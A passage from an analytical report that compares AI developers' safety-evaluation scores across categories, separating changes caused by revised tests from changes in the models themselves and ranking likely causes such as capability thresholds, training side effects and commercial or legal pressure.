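GPT-5.5 Instant allows a direct check. OpenAI scored it in both May and August 2026, so the difference between those two scores mostly reflects changes to the tests. OpenAI also tested the original model and its May update side by side in August, so that difference reflects a change in the model:

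| Category | Same model, May test to August test | Same August test, original model to May update |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | −0.021 | +0.046 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| Extremism | −0.018 | +0.018 |
| Hate | +0.173 | 0.000 |
| Self-harm | −0.034 | +0.031 |
| Gore | −0.099 | +0.193 |
| Sexual content | +0.030 | +0.153 |
| Sexual content involving minors | +0.019 | +0.162 |

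For hate, the change in the test accounts for the whole difference, because the score rose by 0.173 when only the test changed and did not move when the model changed. For self-harm and extremism, changing the test and changing the model had effects of about the same size. The model effect was five times as large as the test effect for sexual content, and more than eight times as large for sexual content involving minors. For gore, the test effect was large, but the model effect was even larger.

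This comparison covers only one model and one unusually large update to the tests. Earlier updates also had big effects on other categories, including nonviolent wrongdoing.

GPT-5's answers about wrongdoing became safer by ordinary standards, although the more permissive policy on wrongdoing could also have led the official scores to exaggerate the improvement. The best evidence comes from the human reviewers in Yuan and colleagues' study, who never saw OpenAI's policy and relied on their own judgment. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was half as large for GPT-5 as for o3. The grader that rated severity did not see the policy either.

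RefusalBench, an outside test, gave successive Claude models identical biology prompts, so changes to Anthropic's own tests could not have caused the jump in refusals between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### The likeliest cause in each category

| Category | Most likely main cause | Next most likely | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Capability thresholds | Commercial demand, for the loosening in August 2026 | High for products, moderate for the models themselves |
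| Chemical weapons | Capability thresholds | Data filtering | Low |
| Cybercrime | Capability thresholds, mainly through filters and vetted access | Commercial demand, which keeps ordinary security work open | Moderate |
| Other illicit behavior | Safe-completion training | OpenAI's revised policy | Moderate |
| Adult sexual content in text | Unplanned effects of training | Commercial demand for fewer caveats | Moderate |
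| Sexual images of real people | Each company's choice of what to allow | Law, from December 2026 | Moderate |
| Sexual content involving minors | Unplanned effects of training, for the swing in scores | Public and legal pressure, for stronger enforcement | Moderate |
| Gore | Unplanned effects of training | Changes to the tests | Low |
| Self-harm and teenagers | Public and legal pressure, for the new rules | Training, for the ups and downs between models | Moderate for the rules, low for the scores |
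| Hate speech | Changes to the tests | Training | Moderate |
| Extremism | Each developer's training choices | Changes to the tests | Low |
| Fraud | No clear change to explain | – | – |

The explanation for biology is the best supported because several kinds of evidence agree. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their reasons in advance, the stricter safeguards arrived with the models they had designated, and outsiders then measured very high refusal rates in some of the products. Every other category lacks at least one of these kinds of evidence. For adult sexual content, OpenAI never announced a cause, so the case for a training fault depends on the fact that scores on minors fell at the same time and an update quickly reversed both declines.

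Gore is the weakest entry. Its scores fell in both the reasoning and Instant models, but the May 2026 update recovered much of the loss only in the Instant models, so there may have been two different causes. OpenAI wanted to allow more violence in fiction from February 2025, so some of the decline could be an intended loosening that went further than its policy permits. Comparing the failed answers with the policy would help show whether the change was accidental or deliberate, but OpenAI publishes only the scores.
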